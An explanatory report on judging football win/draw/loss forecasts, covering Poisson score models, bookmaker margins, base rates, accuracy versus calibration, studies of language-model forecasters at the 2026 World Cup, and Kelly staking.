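# Calibration of win, draw and loss probabilities in football forecasting

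## Football forecasts as three probabilities

A football match forecast gives probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, which sum to 1. Bookmakers publish such forecasts indirectly, through their odds. Statisticians compute them from past results, and companies sell them to the media, as Stats Perform does with *Opta Predictions*. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match how often the outcomes happen. For example, a forecaster is well calibrated at 30% if, among a large number of outcomes given that probability, about 30% happen.

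Footy Stat Machine's *Premier League predictions* (2026) gives a typical set of forecasts. For the round of 1–3 December 2026, the site gave Liverpool a 68% chance of beating Sunderland, with 20% for a draw and 12% for a Sunderland win. Coventry City against Ipswich Town was much more open, with 39% for Coventry, 25% for a draw and 36% for Ipswich. The site also prints predicted scores, which leave out much of the information in the percentages. It predicted 2–1 for both Chelsea against Crystal Palace and Bournemouth against Brighton, although it gave Chelsea a 66% chance of winning and Bournemouth 40%.

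Economists call the predicted score a point forecast because it gives one outcome without its probability. Reade, Singleton and Brown (2020), in *Evaluating Strange Forecasts*, note that public prediction competitions, from the old football pools to the website Superbru with its 1.5 million users, ask for point forecasts. A reader can turn a probability forecast into a pick by taking the most probable outcome, the forecast's top pick, but can't recover the probabilities from the pick.

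This report lists forecasts in the order home win, draw, away win, so 45/28/27 means a 45% chance of a home win, 28% of a draw and 27% of an away win. The draw sits in the middle because a single goal can turn either side's win into a draw, and one of the scoring formulas in a later section depends on this order. The forecasts are for the result after 90 minutes plus stoppage time, so a cup tie that is 1–1 at that point and goes to penalties counts as a draw. Shelopugin and Sirotkin (2026), in *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide*, judge all their forecasts on the 90-minute result because every match has one. They also estimate that extra time adds 38% as many goals as a regular match contains, so a model fitted to 120-minute scores without a correction would overestimate teams' scoring rates.

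### From goals to probabilities

Many models forecast the goals first and derive the result from them. They start with an expected number of goals for each team, say 1.5 for the home side and 1.2 for the visitors. The total of 2.7 is close to the average of 2.69 goals per match that Shelopugin and Sirotkin report. Suppose that goals come at random, so that the home side has roughly a one-in-sixty chance of scoring in any given minute. That assumption, as an article in the mathematics magazine Plus explains, leads directly to the Poisson distribution, in which a team with a mean of m goals scores exactly k with probability

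e^(−m) × m^k / k!

This gives the home side a 22.3% chance of scoring no goals, a 33.5% chance of scoring one and a 25.1% chance of scoring two. The visitors' chances are 30.1%, 36.1% and 21.7%.

If the two teams score independently of each other, the probability of any scoreline is the product of the two separate probabilities. A 1–0 home win has a probability of 33.5% × 30.1%, or 10.1%. Doing this for every pair of scores fills a grid:

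| | Away 0 | Away 1 | Away 2 | Away 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Home 0** | 6.7% | 8.1% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| **Home 1** | 10.1% | 12.1% | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| **Home 2** | 7.6% | 9.1% | 5.4% | 2.2% |
| **Home 3** | 3.8% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.1% |

These sixteen cells hold about 90% of the probability, and higher scores hold the rest. Shelopugin and Sirotkin extend their grid to 14 goals for each team and rescale it so that the cells sum to 1. The draw probability is the sum of the diagonal, where both teams score the same number of goals. The cells below the diagonal sum to the probability of a home win, and those above it to the probability of an away win. With the higher scores included, the example gives a 44.1% chance of a home win, 25.5% of a draw and 30.4% of an away win.

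The most likely single score in the grid is 1–1, even though a home win is by far the most likely result. Similarly, in the 511,759 real matches that Reade and colleagues counted up to January 2019, 1–1 was the most common score, at about 11%, while home sides won roughly 48% of the time. The probability of a result is the sum of the probabilities of all its scores, so 1–1 being the most likely score is not a reason to forecast a draw.

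Models differ most in how they estimate expected goals. Maher (1982), in *Modelling association football scores*, gave each team an attacking strength and a defensive strength. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, uses a descendant of that model for Serie A, the top Italian league. The logarithm of the home side's expected goals is the home advantage plus the home attack rating minus the away defence rating. The away side's rate has the same form without the home advantage. Pitcan estimates the ratings from past scores and gives older matches less weight, so that one played 347 days ago counts half as much as one played today. Shelopugin and Sirotkin instead train a machine-learning model on 52 features of each match, including recent goals scored and conceded, days of rest and the presence of spectators. National teams seldom play one another, which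 makes it hard to estimate much about any particular pairing. *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2026) still models goals, with a Poisson rate for each side, and sums over scorelines to get the outcome probabilities.

Maher concluded that independent Poisson scoring describes football scores reasonably well, with some small systematic differences. The best-known difference is that the model gives too little probability to 0–0 and 1–1. One possible reason, given in the Soccermatics course notes *Unavoidable randomness*, is that teams level at 0–0 appear to settle for the draw. In 1997, Mark Dixon and Stuart Coles proposed a correction that moves a little probability from 1–0 and 0–1 to 0–0 and 1–1 and leaves every other score unchanged. With the strength of correction that Shelopugin and Sirotkin estimated from their data, each of the two draws in the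 grid above gains 0.7 percentage points and each of the two narrow wins loses 0.7, so the forecast of a draw rises from 25.5% to 26.9%. The change is modest for one match, but a model without it would understate draws week after week, which is a calibration error.

Other models predict the result directly, without modelling goals. Diniz, Izbicki and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing probabilistic predictive models applied to football*, built one that needs only counts of wins, draws and losses. Their example is Grêmio against Atlético-PR in the 2014 Brazilian championship. Grêmio had won six, drawn two and lost one of their nine home matches, and Atlético had won two, drawn three and lost four of their nine away. The method adds one to every count so that no outcome gets a probability of zero after a short run of matches. Grêmio's record then implies a 7/12 chance of a home win and Atlético's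 implies 5/12, which average to 50%. The same steps give 29% for the draw and 21% for the away win.

Rating systems also work directly on the result. Elo, which comes from chess, and its relative Glicko give each team a strength rating, update it after every match and turn the difference between two teams' ratings into probabilities. Shelopugin and Sirotkin compared their adapted Glicko model with several goal models on more than 300,000 club matches from seasons not used to train any of the models. The two approaches forecast about equally well overall, but the Glicko model did clearly better in international club matches, where the teams come from leagues that rarely meet.

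### From odds to probabilities

A reader can get a forecast from bookmakers' odds without building a model. Decimal odds are the amount a winning bet returns per unit staked, including the stake. Suppose a bookmaker offers 2.00 on the home win, 3.40 on the draw and 3.90 on the away win. A bet at 2.00 breaks even in the long run if it wins half the time, so the inverse of the odds, 1/2.00 = 50.0%, is a first estimate of the probability of a home win. The inverses for the draw and the away win are 29.4% and 25.6%.

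They sum to 105.1%, which no set of probabilities can do. The extra 5.1% is the bookmaker's margin. A bettor who wanted to collect exactly 1 euro whatever happened would have to stake 50.0 cents on the home win, 29.4 on the draw and 25.6 on the away win, and so would pay about 1.05 euros to get 1 back. The simplest way to remove the margin is to divide each inverse by their sum:

| | Home win | Draw | Away win | Sum |
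|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 2.00 | 3.40 | 3.90 | |
| Inverse of odds | 50.0% | 29.4% | 25.6% | 105.1% |
| Divided by the sum | 47.6% | 28.0% | 24.4% | 100% |

This division assumes that the bookmaker spreads the margin over the three outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, but bookmakers tend to put more of it on unlikely outcomes. This makes outsiders look more likely to win than they are, so Pitcan uses a more elaborate correction. For a match as even as this one, proportional division is a sensible first approximation.

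### Base rates

The natural baseline for a forecast is how often each outcome happens, regardless of which teams are playing. Pitcan's data cover 7,220 matches over nineteen complete Serie A seasons, from 2007–08 to 2025–26. Home sides won 44.1% of the matches, 26.2% were draws and away sides won 29.8%. The base-rate forecast gives these same three probabilities for every match. It uses only the league's history, so a model that cannot improve on it has learned nothing useful about individual matches.

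Base rates vary by competition and period. The Serie A figure for home wins is about four percentage points below the 48% that Reade and colleagues found across a much larger and older collection of matches. It has also fallen, from 47.5% between 2007 and 2013 to 40.2% between 2023 and 2026, according to Pitcan. A forecaster who still used the earlier figure would overestimate home sides' chances of winning by about seven percentage points on average.

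### What one match can show

If a forecaster gives a draw 28%, draws should happen fairly often in matches like this one, so neither a draw nor a home win would show whether the forecast was right. No single result can contradict a forecast unless the forecaster gave an outcome 0% or 100%. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sharpness* gives the example of a meteorologist who announces an 80% chance of rain. Rain the next day gives us slightly more faith in the meteorologist and a dry day slightly less, but to learn much more we need something like a hundred days with the same forecast.

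No football match is ever replayed under identical conditions, so a probability for a single match is hard to check. Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, which takes weather forecasting as its main case, gets around this by collecting all the occasions on which the forecaster gave a probability close to, say, 30%, and looking at how often the event followed. The occasions need not be alike in any other way, and nobody has to decide what the "true" probability of any one event was. A 30% draw in Turin and a 30% away win in Lecce can therefore go into the same group. A later section discusses how best to group forecasts when each match has three outcomes.

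### Accuracy, calibration and sharpness

Accuracy is the share of matches in which the outcome given the highest probability occurred. It does not depend on how high that probability was, so a correct forecast of a home win counts the same at 39% as at 68%.

Calibration means that outcomes happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. It applies to all three probabilities. A forecaster may be right about home wins overall and still underestimate the probability of draws and overestimate that of away wins.

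Sharpness is how far forecasts move from the base rates. Someone who gives 68/20/12 for one match and 25/26/49 for the next is sharper than someone who stays near 44/26/30 throughout. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone. It can therefore be measured before the matches are played, while measuring calibration also requires the results.

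A good forecast needs both calibration and sharpness. Dawid observes that a weather forecaster who always quoted the long-run frequency of rain would be well calibrated. The base-rate forecast in football is also well calibrated as long as the base rates don't change, but it is of little help to anyone who wants to know about a particular match, such as Liverpool against Sunderland. A forecaster can also be very sharp but wrong, since assigning a probability of 90% takes no skill. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend that forecasters be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated.

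Suppose that, in a large number of similar matches, 45% end in a home win, 28% in a draw and 27% in an away win. Forecaster A gives each match probabilities of 45/28/27, and forecaster B gives each 80/12/8. Both have the home win as their top pick every time, so their accuracy is identical. B's forecasts are much sharper, but they give home wins a probability of 80% when only 45% of the matches end that way. Later sections use this example to compute how much worse B does under the scoring rules that forecasters use, and then how much money B loses.

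## The case for counting correct results, and what it misses

Forecasters A and B both get 45% of results right, so counting correct results rates them equally, even though A's probabilities match what happens and B's are far off. Most people still ask about a football forecaster's accuracy first, and they have good reasons.

### What accuracy does well

Anyone can check it. A reader needs only the forecasts and Saturday's scores, and "six out of ten" needs no explanation.

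Accuracy can also score forecasters who never state a probability, which includes most pundits and nearly all fans. *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems built on language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) at the 2026 World Cup. It compared them with the bookmaker BetVictor, with Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on future events, and with the most common prediction among a group of football fans. The fans' pick was right in 69.7% of matches, BetVictor's favourite in 68.3%, Polymarket's in 65.4% and the best system's pick in 70.7%. Because the competitors did not all forecast the same matches at the same time, their ranking means little. The fans gave only picks, so a score for probabilities would have had to leave them out.

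In some contests only the pick counts. The German pool bet TOTO 13er Wette asks players to mark a home win, a draw or an away win for each of thirteen matches. *Beating the average* (2023) calculates the expected profit for players who get 43%, 47% or 50% of their picks right. A few points of accuracy make a large difference. If each pick independently has a 43% chance of being right, the chance of getting all thirteen is 0.43^13, or about 1 in 58,000. At 50% it is 1 in 8,192, about seven times as likely, and the chance of at least ten correct picks rises from 1.4% to 4.6%. An overconfident forecaster and a calibrated one with the same top picks would hand in the same coupon and win the same money.

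Picking the most likely result every time gives the highest expected number of correct results, but it is not always the best way to win a prize. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes the World Cup forecasting contests of the mathematics department at York. If only the winner gets a prize, players in second or third place near the end do better to gamble than to submit their real estimates. Those contests scored probabilities, but the same is true of picks, because a player two points behind with three matches left can't catch the leader by making the same picks.

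### Same picks, same score

A and B are level because both pick the home win every time. Someone who gave the same matches 34/33/33 would also score 45%, and all three would still be level after ten thousand matches. Stating the true probabilities maximizes a forecaster's expected accuracy, but so does stating many false ones. In the terms of a later section, accuracy is a proper score but not a strictly proper one.

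Accuracy also gives all misses equal weight. Spain drew 0–0 with Cape Verde at the 2026 World Cup, after the betting market had given Spain an 89.1% chance of winning. All 13 systems that Wang, Gui and colleagues tested had picked Spain, so each got one miss. A forecaster would also have got one miss whether they had given Spain a 60% or a 97% chance.

In practice, counting correct picks loses enough information to change a comparison between models. Diniz and colleagues tested five models on 1,710 matches from the second halves of nine Brazilian seasons, using three strictly proper scoring rules and the share of wrong picks. Under all three rules, the models differed by more than chance would easily explain (p < 0.01), although the gaps were small. For the share of wrong picks, the p-value was 0.86, so differences that large would be quite ordinary among five equally accurate models. Two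 of the five were also poorly calibrated and gave too much probability to the most frequent outcomes, which could not be learned from the hit rates.

### Why draws are rarely the top pick

About a quarter of matches end in a draw, but forecasters almost never make the draw their top pick. For that, the draw would have to be more probable than either side's win, which requires a probability above one third.

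Suppose that two equal teams each have 1.3 expected goals. If they score independently according to the Poisson distribution, with a mean of m goals each, the cells on the diagonal of the score grid sum to

e^(−2m) × (1 + m² + m⁴/4 + m⁶/36 + …)

For m = 1.3 this is 0.0743 × 3.553, or 26.4%. The two teams share the remaining 73.6% equally, which gives each a 36.8% chance of winning. The draw is therefore ten points behind even when nothing separates the teams. Fewer goals make draws more likely:

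| Expected goals per team | Expected total | Each team's win | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 36.8% | 26.4% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 34.6% | 30.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 32.3% | 35.3% |

For evenly matched teams, the draw becomes the top pick when the expected total falls below about 1.76 goals, compared with an average of 2.69 per match. Even below that total, a small difference between the teams can make a win more likely than a draw. If one side is expected to score 0.9 goals and the other 0.7, the total is 1.6, but the stronger side has a 38% chance of winning and a draw has only a 35% chance.

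Independent Poisson models give draws too little probability, so the real threshold is somewhat higher. The Dixon–Coles correction, at the strength that Shelopugin and Sirotkin estimated, raises the probability of a draw between two teams with 1.3 expected goals each from 26.4% to 27.9%, and moves the threshold to a total of about 1.9 expected goals. *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction* (2025) describes models that go further and shift a fixed share of all the probability onto draws. In the 1.3-goal example, this share would have to exceed 9% before a draw became the most likely result.

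A forecaster who never picks a draw gets every drawn match wrong. In Serie A, where 26.2% of matches are draws, such a forecaster can be right at most 73.8% of the time, and only by calling every other match correctly.

Researchers often describe their models' failure to predict draws as a weakness. In *Combining Machine Learning and Human Experts to Predict Match Outcomes in Football* (2020), three of four models predicted none of the 75 draws in the test set. *Player-Team Heterogeneous Interaction Graph Transformer for Soccer Outcome Prediction* (2025) reports that none of the methods it compared exceeded 37% accuracy on draws, and calls draws a standing challenge for the field. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) asked six language models for a single pick before each of the 104 World Cup matches. Each model picked between 8 and 14 draws, but 27 matches ended level. The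 paper concludes that the models are too conservative about draws.

Picking few draws doesn't show that a forecaster underestimates their probability. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would also pick far fewer draws than occur, because a draw with a 26% chance is a poor pick when another result has a 37% chance. Underestimation can be checked by adding up the forecaster's draw probabilities over all matches and comparing the sum with the number of draws.

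Another study of the same tournament makes this possible. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked four models for all three probabilities, and three of the four were versions of models that Wang, Bian and colleagues also used. The models' average draw probabilities ranged from 22.7% to 23.8%, which implies 24 or 25 draws in 104 matches. There were 27, a difference well within chance, since the standard deviation is about four. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same check to five bookmakers' historical odds and finds that methods that correct for the extra margin on unlikely outcomes imply too few draws, while two standard regression models imply about the right number. Counting correct picks would hardly have revealed that error, since a draw forecast of 23% and one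 of 27% lead to the same pick in most matches.

Draw probabilities also vary little from match to match, partly because few of the variables available to a model help much in predicting draws. *Ordinal versus nominal regression models and the problem of correctly predicting draws* (2017) examines a common type of model that treats home win, draw and away win as steps on a single scale. Such a model can't make full use of a variable that specifically helps predict draws, but the paper finds that this barely worsens its predictions in practice.

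### What to compare a hit rate with

A model's accuracy should be compared with that of picking the home side every time, because home sides win more than a third of matches. Pitcan's 2018 study instead used 33%, the accuracy of guessing at random among the three outcomes, a mistake Pitcan corrected in 2026. The 2018 study reported 53.0% accuracy for Serie A, which made the model look twenty points better than guessing. Picking the home side every time scores 44.1% over Pitcan's nineteen seasons, so the real advantage was about nine points. *Who Will Win It?* (Robberechts, Van Haaren and Davis, 2019) reports a similar share of home wins, 45.2%, across seven European leagues.

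The baseline score also changes over time. On the more recent seasons that Pitcan used for testing, a forecaster who gave each match the base rates up to that point scored only 40.6%, because home advantage had shrunk.

The bookmaker's favourite is a much harder baseline to beat. At the World Cup, the six models that Wang, Bian and colleagues tested were right in 63.9% of matches on average. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 45.2%, and always backing the side favoured by the bookmaker's handicap line would have scored 64.4%. Only one model did better than the handicap favourites, by two matches. This is not surprising, since the models sided with the favourite in 86% to 90% of matches.

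A hit rate also depends on how uneven the matches are. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities for every match would expect a hit rate equal to the average probability of the most likely outcome. That would be 37% over a season of matches between equal teams with 1.3 expected goals each, and 68% over a season of matches like Liverpool against Sunderland. At the World Cup, the models' average hit rate was 86.5% in the round of 32, where many of the matches were lopsided, and 8.3% in the two semi-finals. Wang, Gui and colleagues also split the matches by the betting odds. Their systems picked correctly in 75.5% of matches with a heavy favourite, and in 55.4% of those in which the market gave no outcome more than a 50% chance. So hit rates of 54% in the Premier League and 64% at a World Cup don't show which forecaster is better, because hit rates are comparable only if they cover the same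 matches.

### How noisy a hit rate is

Even on the same matches, luck accounts for much of the difference between forecasters. For a forecaster whose long-run accuracy is p, the standard error of the hit rate over n matches is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

Suppose a forecaster picks the correct result in 54% of matches on average. Over the 380 matches of a Premier League season, the standard error of that share is 2.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 5 points either way. The same forecaster could score 49% one season and 59% the next without any change in skill. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 9,500 matches, or 25 seasons.

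*Modeling outcomes of soccer matches* (2018) shows the effect on real data. One model was right in 48.3% of validation matches and 54.9% of the 206 test matches. Another had the highest accuracy in validation, at 49.0%, but only 50.5% in the test. With 206 matches the standard error is about 3.5 points, so chance alone could explain both the jump and the change of order. Pitcan has since withdrawn a similar conclusion. The methods in the 2018 study scored between 47.2% and 53.0% on 218 matches, a range less than two standard errors wide.

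Comparing two forecasters on the same matches removes some of this noise, because matches in which they make the same pick cancel out, but it leaves few matches to compare. Suppose two forecasters differ in 30 of 380 matches, and one is right in 13, the other in 9, and neither in 8. The leader is four matches ahead, or about one percentage point in accuracy. But 22 tosses of a fair coin, one for each match that only one forecaster got right, would split at least as unevenly as 13–9 more than half the time.

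The way a study picks the favourite in close matches can move its hit rate by several percentage points. Wang, Bian and colleagues took the bookmaker's favourite from a handicap line, and backing it at the 2026 World Cup gave 67 correct results out of 104. Ding and colleagues took the favourite from the odds on the result, and the same strategy gave 71 correct results in the same matches, raising accuracy by about four percentage points.

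Scores that use all the probabilities are noisy too. MacKay considers a forecaster whose probabilities for yes-or-no questions are always ten points off. Under the Brier score, which measures squared error, this forecaster has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. With enough questions the Brier score will separate the two, whereas accuracy never would if the true probability were 60% and the forecaster said 70%, because both would make the same pick.

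### Four models, one set of picks

WC2026-Agents, a study by Ding and colleagues, illustrates this with real forecasters. A day before each of the 104 matches, each of four models searched the web, gave its three probabilities and staked up to 100 virtual dollars on an outcome. The researchers settled the bets at real odds and also scored those odds as a fifth forecaster, after removing the bookmaker's margin.

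The table includes two measures that later sections explain in full, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the sum of the squared gaps between the three probabilities and the result, with the outcome that happened coded as 1 and the others as 0. The calibration error is the average gap, across groups of similar forecasts, between the stated probability of the top pick and how often that pick was right.

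| | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Bets | Betting return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.4705 | 0.116 | 73 | −18.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 0.4729 | 0.111 | 55 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.4828 | 0.068 | 103 | +3.7% |
| Grok | 68.3% | 0.4706 | 0.097 | 104 | +10.3% |
| Betting market | 68.3% | 0.4688 | | | |

All four models made the same top pick in 92% of matches. In each of the other eight matches, one model's pick differed from the rest, usually Gemini's, and the market odds were close to even. The difference between the lowest accuracy, 65.4%, and the highest, 68.3%, is three matches.

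None of the models beat the market's Brier score overall, but Claude and Grok came within 0.002 of it. Both also did slightly better than the market on the log score, another measure of the full forecast, and three of the four models had better Brier scores than the market in the knockout rounds. Over 104 matches, these differences are too small to separate Claude and Grok from the market. The models' results were close to the market's largely because the models drew on its odds. Their probabilities for the first-named team had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the odds.

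The models' calibration differed more than their picks did. All four were underconfident, meaning that their top picks won more often than their probabilities implied. Gemini had the smallest calibration error but the worst Brier score, which is possible because the calibration error covers only the top pick and doesn't measure how well a forecaster tells one match from another. Some of the underconfidence was probably luck, because favourites did unusually well at this tournament. Teams that the market gave about a 62% chance won 78% of the time.

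The betting returns ranged from −18% to +10%, although the models' top picks were almost identical. The models did not always bet on their top picks, and they staked very different amounts. Claude's top picks were right in 66.4% of matches, but only 32.9% of its bets won, because 58% of them went against the market's favourite. Those bets lost 24% of the money staked on them. According to the paper's abstract, betting against the market lost money for all four models, but the results table shows a 33% profit on Grok's bets against the favourite. Grok made only five of these bets, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

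These returns are a poor guide to which model would do better next time. At the odds Claude got, the standard error of the return on 73 equal bets is about 14 percentage points, so a loss of 18% is not far outside what bad luck could produce. Betting $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have made $1,041, a return of 10%, about as good as the best of the four models.

### One confidence number per match

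Shianifar and Faiud (2026), in *AI World Cup 2026*, asked ten AI assistants for a single forecast of the whole tournament before it began. Each assistant predicted the scores of the 72 group matches, the group tables and the knockout bracket. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the most group match results correctly, 46 (63.89%), but finished sixth overall. GPT-5.5 Thinking finished first with 42, and the five other assistants with 42 finished fourth, fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth.

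This has more to do with the points system than with any weakness of accuracy as a measure. A correct group match prediction earned at most 11 points, while correctly placing a team in every round up to the final earned 32, and correctly picking it as champion earned another 20. Total points correlated at 0.986 with knockout points but at only 0.055 with group match points. GPT-5.5 Thinking was the only assistant to pick Spain, the eventual champion. Accuracy could not have separated the assistants reliably either, since their scores ranged only from 42 to 46 and each had a standard error of about four matches.

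The assistants also gave a confidence value for every group match. Their average confidence ranged from 61% to 73% and had almost no relationship with their accuracy (r = −0.060, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). These figures are not enough to conclude that the assistants were badly calibrated. Shianifar and Faiud warn against reading them as a full calibration analysis, and there are several reasons to agree with them.

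The correlation of −0.060 is based on only ten assistants, so its 95% interval is wide, running from about −0.66 to +0.59. The assistants' accuracies were also so close together that random variation would have hidden any relationship.

It is also unclear whether the confidence value each assistant attached to its predicted score, such as 2–1, was the probability of that exact score or of the result. The average confidence was 66.7%, while the assistants got the exact score right in 10.1% of matches and the result right in 59.7%. They were therefore overconfident by about 57 percentage points if the value referred to the exact score, and by about seven if it referred to the result.

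Even a number that clearly referred to the result would cover only one of the three outcomes. A 60% chance of a home win could go with a 30% chance of a draw and a 10% chance of a loss, or the reverse, so readers couldn't use it to judge the forecaster's draw probabilities.

Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives the top pick 80% in half of the matches and 40% in the other half, and is right 60% of the time in both. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 60%, although every probability is wrong by twenty points. A calibration test has to compare forecasts with results separately for the 80% matches and the 40% matches. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by collecting all three probabilities for each match and recording the model's confidence separately, without treating it as the probability that the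 pick is right.

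## The case for calibration: decisions use the probability itself

Forecasters A and B have the same top pick in every match, so their pool coupons would be identical. But a bettor who follows one of them compares each probability with a price, then decides how much to stake. A league-table forecast adds up hundreds of match probabilities. Calibration matters because all these steps use the probability itself, so an error in it carries through to the result even when the pick is right.

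### A single bet

If an outcome has probability p and the bookmaker offers decimal odds of o, the expected return per unit staked is

p × o − 1

This is zero at the break-even probability, p = 1/o. Take the odds from the first section, 2.00 for the home win, 3.40 for the draw and 3.90 for the away win, and matches that end 45/28/27:

| | Odds | Break-even probability | A's probability | A's expected return | B's probability | B's expected return |
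|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 2.00 | 50.0% | 45% | −10.0% | 80% | +60.0% |
| Draw | 3.40 | 29.4% | 28% | −4.8% | 12% | −59.2% |
| Away win | 3.90 | 25.6% | 27% | +5.3% | 8% | −68.8% |

B backs the home side and expects to make 60 cents on every euro. Home sides win only 45% of these matches, so B loses an average of 10 cents per euro. A's probabilities are the true ones, so A's expected returns are correct. A rates the home win as the most likely result but backs the away side, the least likely of the three. That bet loses 73 times in 100 but earns 5.3% in the long run.

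The effect of an error grows with the odds. Overestimating an outcome's probability by one percentage point inflates its expected return by two points at odds of 2.00 and by eleven points at odds of 11.00, so small errors on outsiders are expensive. But many errors don't change a single yes-or-no decision. Someone who gave the home side 35% would decline the bet at 2.00 just as A does, because any forecast below 50% leads to the same decision.

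### How much to stake

B's mistake costs 10% of the stake, so the damage depends on how much B bets. Betting to maximize the expected bankroll leads to almost certain ruin. In *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, Ferguson describes a bet offered on each of 20 days that doubles the stake with probability 2/3 and loses it otherwise. Betting everything every day gives the highest expected fortune, 315 times the starting sum, because winning all 20 bets multiplies the money by about a million. The chance of winning all 20 is 0.03%, and a bettor who loses any of them has nothing left.

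Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, proposed maximizing the long-run growth rate instead. Suppose a bettor stakes a fraction f of the bankroll each time. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f(o − 1) and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In a long series of bets, a share p of them win, so the average growth per bet, in logarithms, is

g(f) = p × ln(1 + f(o − 1)) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

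Growth is highest where the slope of this function is zero, which happens when

p(o − 1) / (1 + f(o − 1)) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

Solving for f gives the Kelly stake:

f = (p × o − 1) / (o − 1)

The Kelly fraction is the expected return divided by the profit on a winning unit. If the expected return is negative, the bettor doesn't bet. In Ferguson's example the formula gives one third of the bankroll, and in a typical run the bettor's fortune roughly triples over the 20 days. Kelly proved that, with probability 1, someone who stakes this fraction will eventually overtake anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stay ahead.

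With p = 80% and o = 2.00, B's stake is 0.60/1.00, or 60% of the bankroll. B expects this to produce growth of 21% per bet. With the true probability of 45%, the growth is

0.45 × ln(1.6) + 0.55 × ln(0.4) = −0.292

so the bankroll shrinks by about 25% per bet in a typical run, and after ten bets about 5% of it is left. The average over all possible runs falls by only 6% per bet, but a few very lucky runs account for much of that average.

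A stakes 0.053/2.90, or 1.8%, of the bankroll on the away side. The bankroll then grows by only about 0.05% per bet, because the bookmaker's probabilities are nearly right too. If A could find the same bet 380 times, the growth would total about 20%, with roughly a 40% chance of finishing below the starting sum.

These stakes treat each bet as the only one available on the match. Under Kelly's full rule for several outcomes, a bettor can also back an outcome with a negative expected return as a hedge. B would then add a 0.6% stake on the draw, which hardly changes B's losses.

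Overconfidence can ruin a bettor even when the bet is a good one. Suppose the home side really has a 55% chance at odds of 2.00, an expected return of 10%. The table shows what happens to bettors who use the Kelly formula with different beliefs:

| Believed probability | Kelly stake | Actual growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 52.5% | 5% | +0.38% |
| 55% (correct) | 10% | +0.50% |
| 57.5% | 15% | +0.37% |
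| 60% | 20% | −0.01% |
| 65% | 30% | −1.6% |
| 70% | 40% | −4.4% |

A belief five points too high reduces growth to zero, and with anything higher the bankroll shrinks even though every bet is favourable. A belief that is too low never makes growth negative on this bet. This is why, as MacKay notes, many bettors stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Staking half of it reduces growth by about a quarter and leaves room for a good deal of error in the probability.

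Experiments with real odds show the same danger. In a backtest in *An Investigation of Sports Betting Selection and Sizing* (Beggy, Kim and colleagues, 2023), the formula once put 90% of the bankroll on a bet that lost. In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), AI agents bet on a Premier League season and made consistent errors on draws or outsiders in 22 of 25 runs. Six runs lost the whole bankroll, though careless staking also contributed.

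### Growth and the log score

There is a way of betting in which the cost of a bad forecast can be read directly from the forecast's score. Suppose each forecaster spreads the whole bankroll over the three outcomes in proportion to the forecast, so that A puts 45% on the home win, 28% on the draw and 27% on the away win. One of the three bets always wins. If the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of q and the odds on it were o, the match multiplies the bankroll by q × o. In logarithms, the growth is

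ln(q) + ln(o)

Both forecasters bet at the same odds, so ln(o) cancels when one growth is subtracted from the other, leaving ln(q) for A minus ln(q) for B. The log score, discussed in the next section, is −ln(q). The difference between the two bettors' growth therefore equals the difference between their log scores, whatever odds the bookmaker offers.

For the 45/28/27 matches, A's expected log score is

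−(0.45 × ln 0.45 + 0.28 × ln 0.28 + 0.27 × ln 0.27) = 1.069

B's is 1.376. The difference of 0.307 means that B's bankroll shrinks by about 26% per match relative to A's.

At the example odds, A's bankroll falls by 4.6% per match and B's by 30%. A loses money despite having the right probabilities, because anyone who covers all three outcomes pays the bookmaker's margin on the entire bankroll. Without the margin, A would gain about 0.2% per match. Kelly showed that, at odds with no margin, a bankroll grows fastest when the gambler divides it among the outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. The odds affect how fast it grows but not how the gambler should divide it. With a margin, it is better to hold most of the money back, as A does with the 1.8% stake. When bettors select bets this way, the difference in their growth no longer exactly equals the difference in their log scores.

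*Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory* (Roulston and Smith, 2002) applies the same result to a bookmaker who sets margin-free odds from a forecast. A gambler's expected growth is the bookmaker's expected log score minus the gambler's own, so only a gambler with the lower score can expect to make money.

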